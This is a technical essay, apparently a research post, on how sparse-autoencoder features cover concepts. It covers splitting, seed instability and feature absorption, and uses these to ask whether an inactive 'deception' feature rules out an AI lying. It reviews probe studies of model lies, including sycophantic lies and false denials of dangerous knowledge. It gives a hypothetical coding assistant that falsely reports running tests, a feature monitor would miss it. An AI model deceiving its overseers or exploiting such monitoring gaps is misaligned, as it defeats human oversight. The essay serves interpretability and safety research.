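In a test of whether these decompositions made sense, GPT-4o-mini received the descriptions of the meta-features active for one original feature and had to pick that feature's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features, and telling Einstein from rugby is much easier than telling him from another physicist. The meta-features also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses almost half of what distinguishes the original features.

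There is better evidence that the parts are more than convenient labels. The meta-features resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So a feature in a large dictionary can include part of "scientist" that a smaller dictionary would represent with a separate feature. In the equation for c·x, this is one way another feature can contribute to a concept while the tracked feature is zero.

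### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts would be spread over several features even if an SAE never split or combined anything that has its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines an irreducible multi-dimensional feature as one that no rotation or shift can separate into simpler parts. A feature does not qualify if it can be separated into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or that never occur together, as with dog breeds.

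The researchers searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE features with similar directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time and examining the resulting shape. In GPT-2, they found circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century as well as the weekdays. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months and used them in calculations. When the researchers moved its representation of Monday to another point on the circle, it gave a different answer to the question of which day comes two days after Monday. In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token.

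An SAE could represent a circle with two features that span its plane, but both would usually have to be active at once. It can save on sparsity by learning many features that point to different parts of the circle, so that only one or a few are active at a time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 features trained on points from a circle. SAEs with more features could reduce their total loss slightly by having each one fire on a smaller arc. An idealised version shows the trade-off. Suppose the features are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active, at the level that fits best:

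| Features | Share of the circle each one covers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 18% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 24 | 4.2% | 0.6% |

Reconstruction improves with every added feature, while L0 stays at 1 and each feature covers less. Someone who judged these SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity would choose the one whose features each cover the least.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a messier version of this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained five types of SAE and examined concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. Every type spread each concept over many partly redundant features that responded to limited ranges, rather than over a compact group. When the concept was the calendar year, most SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit.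 The last-digit features fired once every ten years, so a researcher who saw one fire on 1987 and 1997 could easily mistake it for a feature for recent history.

What lies between the points is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Monday" moved the representation a little towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Clock times moved the representation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the representation along the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour. In almost 50,000 excerpts of web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, with empty space between them. If this is right, one feature per day is a sensible way to divide the circle,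 but the Monday feature still doesn't represent the other six days.

A concept with several dimensions may still have a direction that all its instances share. Engels and colleagues noticed that their circles were closer to cones, with an extra dimension for how strongly a date is present. A linear probe might use that dimension to detect that some weekday is present, even if each SAE feature responds to only one or two weekdays.

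### Different lies have different directions

Deception could have the same structure, with some directions that many lies share and others specific to one kind. Most of the evidence comes from linear probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on another. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank honest statements above lies.

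Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims expertise. Some of these may not be lies, since a model that defers to a mathematician could have changed its estimate of the right answer.

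When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on every kind. So a general direction exists, and poor transfer between two probes doesn't rule one out. Narrow directions also exist. After the researchers removed four general directions from the activations, new probes could still detect truth within one kind of data, but did little better than chance on the others. The model may not use the general directions much. Pushing activations along the narrow ones made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general one made it slightly worse.

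The separation also depends on training. Probes trained on the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.62 after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. A detector that catches sycophantic lies in one version of a model could therefore miss more of them in the next.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a much larger gap. They trained probes on direct lies from a dialogue dataset and tested them at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1. When the model followed an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, a standard linear probe caught 91% of the lies at one depth and 99% at the other. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the same kind of probe caught at most 1%. Its AUROC on these denials was 0.14 and 0.13, which means it usually ranked them as more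 honest than the honest answers.

The denials were still detectable. Probes trained on half of the same set, using activations from a follow-up question asking whether the answer had been deceptive, scored about 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues say that differences between their training and test texts probably contributed to the reversal, so the reversal may partly reflect style and subject matter.

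*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) separates two candidate directions. The "persona" direction comes from contrasting honest and deceptive role-play, and the "knowledge" direction comes from contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, with every question followed by the same scripted denial. The persona direction ranked lies better than probes trained on single datasets in three of four models, but on lies about what the model knows, it mostly tracked the wording of the reply. The sum of the two directions ranked lies better than a supervised probe on all four models, though both were close to chance on one of them.

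Even one instructed lie may involve several directions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares cases where a model answered honestly, lied as instructed, or failed to lie when told to. One direction reflected the instruction to lie whether or not the model succeeded, and another distinguished successful lies from both honest answers and failed lies. A feature aligned with either direction could reasonably be labelled "lying", but only one aligned with the first would also fire on failed lies.

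These results are about probes, so they do not establish how many deception features any SAE has. An SAE could learn the general direction that Ying and colleagues found. But nothing in its loss favours a general feature over a set of narrow ones, and sparsity favours the narrow ones when they allow fewer features to be active.

### When splitting breaks an inactivity claim

Splitting does not undermine an inactivity claim that covers all the parts. The three base64 features together respond to what the original one did, so if all three are inactive, that is about as informative as the original being inactive. Chanin and colleagues similarly say that the two L features are still easy to identify and may even be more useful than a single one. Tracking more features does produce more false alarms, because each feature adds its own.

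The claim fails when someone tracks one of a concept's features and treats it as the whole concept. Suppose an SAE has three deception features that fire on 50%, 30% and 20% of deceptive passages, with no overlap and almost no false alarms. If none of the three fires, deception is ruled out. If we track only the first and it doesn't fire, that only halves the odds of deception. And if the model's own lies are all of the third kind, the first feature's failure to fire is no evidence against deception by the model.

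Similarity of direction is an unreliable guide to finding all the parts of a concept. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether several measures of similarity would group features they already knew belonged to the same concept. Similarity of direction failed to group them. Statistics on which features fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better, but the researchers still call this kind of grouping unreliable. If deception is spread across features by composition, there may also be hundreds of parts, each with a label that mentions its subject matter more prominently than the deception.

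## How does a feature's coverage depend on the dictionary it came from?

A feature can't cover a concept unless the dictionary has a feature for it. Even for the same language model, whether it does depends partly on how many features the SAE has, what text it was trained on, and the random numbers its training started from. Two researchers who study the same model with different SAEs may therefore track different "deception" features, or one of them may find none.

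### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept or some part of it. A description of mid-century physicists with Feynman as one example would fail, but a description with "especially" before his name would barely pass.

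In this test, only about 60% of London's boroughs had a feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary, although the model can name all of them and even dozens of streets in many of them. A dictionary could have a similar gap for deception, with features for some varieties and none for others that the model can describe just as well.

The researchers studied what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names so they could count how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely usually did not. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept was more than 50% likely to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly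 below one divided by the number of alive features.

A feature is alive if it fires at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, and dead if it never does. Dead features take up a growing share of the larger dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Dead features | Alive features | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
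| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

A dead feature never fires on any input, so its inactivity during a safety test is not evidence about what the model is doing. Some features that appear dead in a sample may just be rare. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of firing in a sample of ten million.

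Templeton and colleagues use the frequency rule to estimate how large a dictionary would have to be. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive features to have one for that concept alone. With 65% of features dead, it would need almost three billion in total. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion.

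The rule matters little for deception in general, which is common in text. It is more worrying for the kinds of deception that a safety argument is about, such as an AI system misleading its testers, because ordinary text describes them far less often. The difference is hard to estimate because there is no single word to count for a model hiding its reasons, as there was for the researchers with "zinc".

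They also point out that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because several related features can express it together. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Some features in a larger dictionary are finer versions of features in a smaller one, a pattern called feature splitting. Others represent things the smaller dictionary leaves out. For example, the 4-million-feature and 34-million-feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have a group of earthquake features, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the closest features of the 1-million-feature dictionary.

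Leask and colleagues used SAE stitching to tell these two cases apart. In one experiment, they took dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They added features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction error rose or fell. Each added feature contributed its activation times its direction to the smaller SAE's reconstruction.

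For example, suppose an activation contains two perpendicular directions, "city" and "earthquake", each at strength 1. The small dictionary has a perfect city feature but no earthquake feature, so its squared error is 1. Adding an earthquake feature reduces the error to 0. Adding a second city feature instead raises it to 2, because the reconstruction then includes the city direction twice.

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the effect of adding a feature to the smaller dictionary depended on how closely it resembled a feature already there. Adding a feature usually reduced the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every existing feature. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Adding a more similar feature usually increased the error. Leask and colleagues called the first group novel features and the second reconstruction features.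 They could still add reconstruction features by removing the matching ones from the smaller dictionary at the same time. By adding novel features and swapping the rest, they moved in stages from 768 features to 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step.

The novel features show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Some of their error comes from information they lack altogether, rather than from describing things too coarsely. But the 0.7 cutoff is a rule of thumb, and the researchers used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the number of novel features depends on the cutoff chosen. A novel feature that lowers the error also doesn't necessarily match a concept a person would recognise.

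*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives a reason to doubt that a large enough dictionary will have a feature for every concept. An SAE may use its extra features to divide a circle, or another common multi-dimensional concept, into ever smaller pieces, and never learn the rarer concepts. The billion-feature estimate would then be too low.

Dictionary size affects common and rare concepts differently. A small dictionary may have one feature that covers most of a common concept and none for a rare one. A large dictionary may have a feature for the rare concept but split the common one across several. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Any claim about a feature's coverage therefore depends on the choice of dictionary.

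### The text used for training

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, tested whether SAEs that differed only in their training text could rebuild the model's refusal direction from a few interpretable features. An SAE trained on web text could not, and its most refusal-related feature was coarse and steered the model less well than the refusal direction itself. Either the SAE lacked the relevant concepts or it had scattered them over many features. An SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the direction more sparsely and had more useful features for steering.

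The SAE's training data matters even when the model clearly represents the concept. This evidence comes from only one direction in one small model, but the problem is likely to be wider. Web pages contain many examples of people deceiving each other but very few of AI assistants deceiving their users, so an SAE trained on web text is much more likely to learn the first kind of deception.

The choice of activations within a body of text also affects the features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared random samples of activations with samples whose activations were chosen to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of matched comparisons, but the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately. Spread-out samples might also help an SAE learn rare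 concepts, but the comparison did not test this directly.

### The random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a value called a seed. If SAEs discovered a fixed set of features that the model uses, changing the seed should hardly change the features they find.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

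By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased overlap.

Some of the features that fail to reappear are meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated and fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never learn that the first feature existed.

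For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than 30% or 42%, but the test was easier, since it compared only decoder directions, and the dictionaries were smaller.

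They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions vary a good deal between types of SAE, even at similar sparsity:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

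Here the most accurate SAE is also the least reproducible. More training lowers the share of unstable features, but in the TopK SAEs that share levelled off at about 8% with ten billion tokens.

For most purposes the unstable features matter less. They fire less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them has little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. Many respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. This is somewhat reassuring for a safety argument, since a broad concept like deception is more like what the stable features respond to. But these effects are averaged over ordinary text, and a feature for a rare kind of misconduct could have little effect on average and a large one when that misconduct occurs.

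Although the unstable features don't individually reappear across seeds, together they occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues think SAEs often divide this shared region in different ways. They reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 features that pointed in independent directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

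For example, suppose an SAE has too few features to represent each day on the days-of-the-week circle separately, so neighbouring days share a feature. One seed might produce a feature for Friday and Saturday, and another a feature for Saturday and Sunday. Both SAEs could reconstruct the circle equally well, but only the second has a feature for the weekend. The closest feature in the first covers half the weekend and also fires on Fridays.

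However, features with similar directions can differ in coverage, because the encoder determines which inputs they fire on. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in vision models. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its partner from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

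At the layer itself, the same measure of difference has a simple formula:

difference = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' activity matches from token to token (1 is a perfect match), and r is the second feature's overall activity relative to the first's. Suppose the directions are nearly identical (c = 0.95) and the features are equally active overall (r = 1). If their activity matches closely (ρ = 0.95), the difference is about 0.2 and the pair passes. If they often fire on different tokens (ρ = 0.6), the difference is 0.86 and the pair fails badly. Comparing only directions would lead a researcher to count each pair as a single feature.

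The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch of tokens rather than the number on each token, the share of matching features rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction with the smaller amounts of data was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's individual features have stabilized.

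Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data would eventually lead SAEs to learn the same features if training gets close to the best possible solution and all of the best solutions contain the same features. The weekday example fails the second condition because several ways of dividing the circle are equally good, so no amount of data would determine which one an SAE learns.

### Do trained features beat random ones?

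All of this assumes that training finds useful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption, first with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared in more than 6% of activations, others in only about one in 300,000. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and L0.

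All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs found 43% of the true directions, but the other three types found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that an SAE with 3,200 features should learn roughly the directions that appear more often than once in 3,200 activations, which here is about 54% of the true directions. Only TopK came fairly close to that.

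When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 directions equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them and a BatchTopK SAE found three. So rarity was not the only obstacle for the three weaker types of SAE. The test may be harder than real life in one respect, because 20 active directions in 100 dimensions interfere with each other a lot. The SAEs in the main experiments on Gemma 2 2B used 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, which is much less crowded. But the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, which the researchers expect to make the task easier.

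In real models nobody knows the true features, so they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. One version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values and another did the same with its encoder directions. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

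| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probes are k-sparse and test for concepts such as sentiment and profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its other answers about Paris. Feature descriptions were also nearly as accurate for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90).

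The single-feature probe is the most relevant to coverage because a researcher might use it to pick a feature to track. A trained dictionary's best feature beat a random-decoder dictionary's best feature by only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size, because some of the tens of thousands of features will line up with any given concept by chance. If each feature fired at random on half of all passages, one in 65,536 would perfectly separate eight deceptive passages from eight honest ones, so a dictionary of 73,728 features, the size used here, would contain about one on average. Testing the chosen feature on fresh passages would reveal that the match was a coincidence.

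These baselines are only partly random, though. In the random-decoder version, training still adjusts the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. In the version that stays near its starting point, a direction of length 1 can have a component of length 0.6 that training can set freely, which allows a lot of variation in a space of 2,304 dimensions. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the one that did best on the single-feature probe did worst on causal editing.

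Across three sets of experiments, the trained SAEs still explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right to me given these numbers.

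Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models. In the larger models, descriptions of the features scored about as well as they did for the trained versions, although a random model has learned nothing. But features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A feature that fires only on the word "deceive" would be easy to describe accurately but would cover almost none of a model's own deception.

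Reproducibility across seeds partly answers both studies. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the features' descriptions could still score highly. Li paired trained features with features from SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and no pair passed the removal test. A feature that reappears across seeds, with the same effect when removed, is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a large dictionary. It may still be narrow, since SAEs trained on the same text can all learn the same narrow feature, such as one for lies in spy novels.

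## Why does a feature fall silent on examples it should cover?

A feature can have gaps even if it reappears across seeds and looks general in every example a researcher reads. The best-studied cause is what Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. A general feature fails to activate on some instances of its concept because a narrower feature, active on the same token, already supplies the general feature's direction. Unlike ordinary splitting, which produces parts that are easy to recognise, absorption leaves a feature that seems to cover the whole concept but has exceptions that look arbitrary.

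### The word that the S feature misses

Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. One feature appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. It does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in the same activation. The feature that fires instead responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word.

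The S feature contributes nothing on this token, but the "short" feature contributes roughly what the S feature normally would. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly on this token as the S feature does on other words. A feature's contribution is its activity times its cosine similarity with the probe's direction, so the two differences roughly cancel.

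A small overlap could be a coincidence, so the researchers ran two ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure what changes. In one, they showed the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". They then set each feature's activity on that word to zero, one feature at a time, and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other feature lowered it by less than 0.5.

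This shows that the model relied on the "short" feature, but perhaps on some part of it unrelated to the letter S. For the second ablation, the researchers took the S direction out of the "short" feature and removed only what was left. This no longer had a large effect, so the model had been getting the first letter of "short" from the small part of the feature that points along S.

Steering tests can hide such gaps. In another experiment, the researchers turned off the feature for a word's real first letter and turned on the feature for a different letter. With the best SAEs, this changed the model's answers substantially on average, but the answers switched completely for some words and did not change at all for others.

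### Why training leaves the gap

Every instance of "short" is also an instance of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call such a pair a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. Once the child's feature is active, activating the parent's feature too is redundant but still increases the sparsity penalty.

They prove that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's. (In this proof, f₁ and f₂ are directions rather than activity levels.) A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's feature carries:

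| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When only the parent concept is present, the activation is f₁. The parent's feature has an activity of 1, the child's has 0, and the decoder returns f₁. When both concepts are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent's feature then has an activity of 1 − δ and the child's has 1, so the decoder returns:

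(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ. The sparsity cost, however, depends on δ. If both concepts are present on a share p₁₁ of tokens, and the parent alone on a share p₁₀, the average total activity is:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. Without absorption, the sparsity penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. With full absorption, it is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, but the parent's feature is active on 20 of every 25 tokens that contain its concept, so its coverage is 80%. Its precision is still perfect and its decoder direction is still exactly f₁, so inspecting its direction or its strongest examples would not reveal the missing 20%.

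The proof assumes that the two directions are at right angles, that each concept has a fixed strength of 1, and that the child never appears without the parent. It also assumes that the SAE has no biases, uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and reconstructs everything else perfectly. The proof compares only the SAEs in the table, so it shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it.

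The child's decoder direction, f₂ + δf₁, is longer than 1 whenever δ is above zero. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the child's feature must fire more strongly to compensate, at √2 under full absorption. In these SAEs, full absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty, but only from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of to 0.25.

In toy models, training can make a feature fall silent on inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular directions, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and trained an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four directions when they appeared independently. But when one of the rarer directions appeared only together with the common one, the common direction's feature stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer direction's feature became a mixture of both directions.

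A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but it can activate only a limited number of features. Absorption frees a place for another feature, which improves the reconstruction. A toy version with BatchTopK showed the same pattern.

### A hypothetical deception feature

Suppose that 40 of every 100 deceptive passages in an SAE's training text are false reports of finished work, such as a coding assistant saying that it ran tests it never ran. These reports are common enough for the SAE to learn a separate feature for them. Because every such report is deceptive, that feature can represent the deception as well, and the general deception feature can stay silent on these reports without harming the reconstruction. The general feature still fires on the other 60 passages. Researchers label it "deception" because its strongest examples are all deceptive and adding its direction to the model's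 activations makes the model more deceptive.

This feature's coverage is 60% on text like the training text. If it almost never fires by mistake, its inactivity multiplies the odds of deception by 0.4. Suppose someone uses it to monitor a coding assistant, and 90% of that assistant's deceptions are false reports of finished work. Coverage falls to 10%, and inactivity multiplies the odds by 0.9, so it is very weak evidence against deception.

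The proof suggests that common kinds of deception are especially prone to absorption. The saving from absorption is δp₁₁, which grows as the child appears more often. Common concepts are also the most likely to get their own features. A kind of deception too rare to have its own feature cannot be absorbed this way, although the general feature may miss it for other reasons.

Tracking the narrower feature as well would cover the missed examples, but that feature could be hard to find. Its label might refer only to software tests, and its direction might be weakly aligned with the probe. Most of the absorbing features that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine similarity with the probe of only about 0.05 to 0.15.

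### Partial absorption and thresholds

In the proof every concept has a fixed strength. In a real model strengths vary, and the parent's feature may fire weakly instead of going silent. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They produced it by letting the parent's strength vary in their toy model:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Activity of parent's feature | Activity of child's feature |
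|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever it fires, regardless of the parent's actual strength. The parent's feature supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child's feature already covers all of it, so the parent's feature is silent.

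The parent's feature can fire more weakly when the child is present, even if the child sometimes appears without the parent. With the parent absent from 5% of the child's appearances, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was present alone.

Partial absorption makes it hard to choose a threshold for calling a feature inactive. In the table, the same concept at the same strength gives a reading of 1.00 on one input and 0.22 on another. A threshold of 0.5 would count the second as inactive. Lowering the threshold to zero would count it as active, but would also admit every weak false alarm and still miss the last row.

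Anthropic's 99th-percentile cutoff for Claude Mythos Preview is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to review, but a partly absorbed feature could respond to misconduct and still stay below the cutoff. Anyone who claims a feature was inactive should therefore report its highest observed activity, not just that it was below the cutoff.

### Measuring absorption

To measure how often absorption occurs, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probes to find the main features for each letter, including any split ones. They then collected the words for which a linear probe identified the letter correctly but none of these features activated. For each word, they estimated how much every active feature contributed to the model's spelling. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the most important feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0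 larger than any other feature's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

This rate is probably an underestimate. It omits words on which a main feature fires weakly, so it would record no absorption in the second and third rows of the table. It also omits cases where several features share the parent's direction. It can be measured only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the original word's features no longer affects the spelling. The researchers accepted these limits because they wanted to establish beyond doubt that absorption occurs. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including those for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

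Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the rate with a score that counts partial and shared absorption. They measure how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction instead of removing features and watching the spelling, so the score works at every layer. On a word that the probe gets right, if the main features supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains, the score is:

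score = A / (A + M)

Here M is the contribution of the main features and A is the contribution of other features that point along the probe's direction. In the second row of the table, M is 0.22 and A is about 0.78, so the score is 78%. The overall score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so higher is better.

The new score may have the opposite problem. With the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, any feature that adds a positive amount along the letter's direction counts towards A, however little it overlaps with that direction, so some of A may be ordinary interference between features. The score also ignores reconstruction error, so any part of the letter's direction that the SAE fails to reconstruct appears in neither A nor M.

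The absorption measure's reliability is also less certain than that of some other SAEBench measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of these measures for noise and validity and concluded that researchers should stop using two. Chanin did not check the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than rating an SAE's overall quality.

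### Width and sparsity

By both measures, wider and sparser SAEs have more absorption. Chanin and colleagues found this trend across the Gemma Scope SAEs, with large differences between letters and no clear pattern by layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with up to 65,000 features each. Absorption got worse with width for all seven types, though only slightly for one that learns several levels of detail at once.

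Wider dictionaries have room for rarer concepts, so more words get their own features, any of which could absorb a more general feature. Training for greater sparsity also discourages redundant activity more strongly.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, remeasured absorption in 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They counted a word as absorbed if the letter's main features were silent and another feature supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The absorption rate, averaged over the 26 letters, was 22% to 32% in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 40, and at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more.

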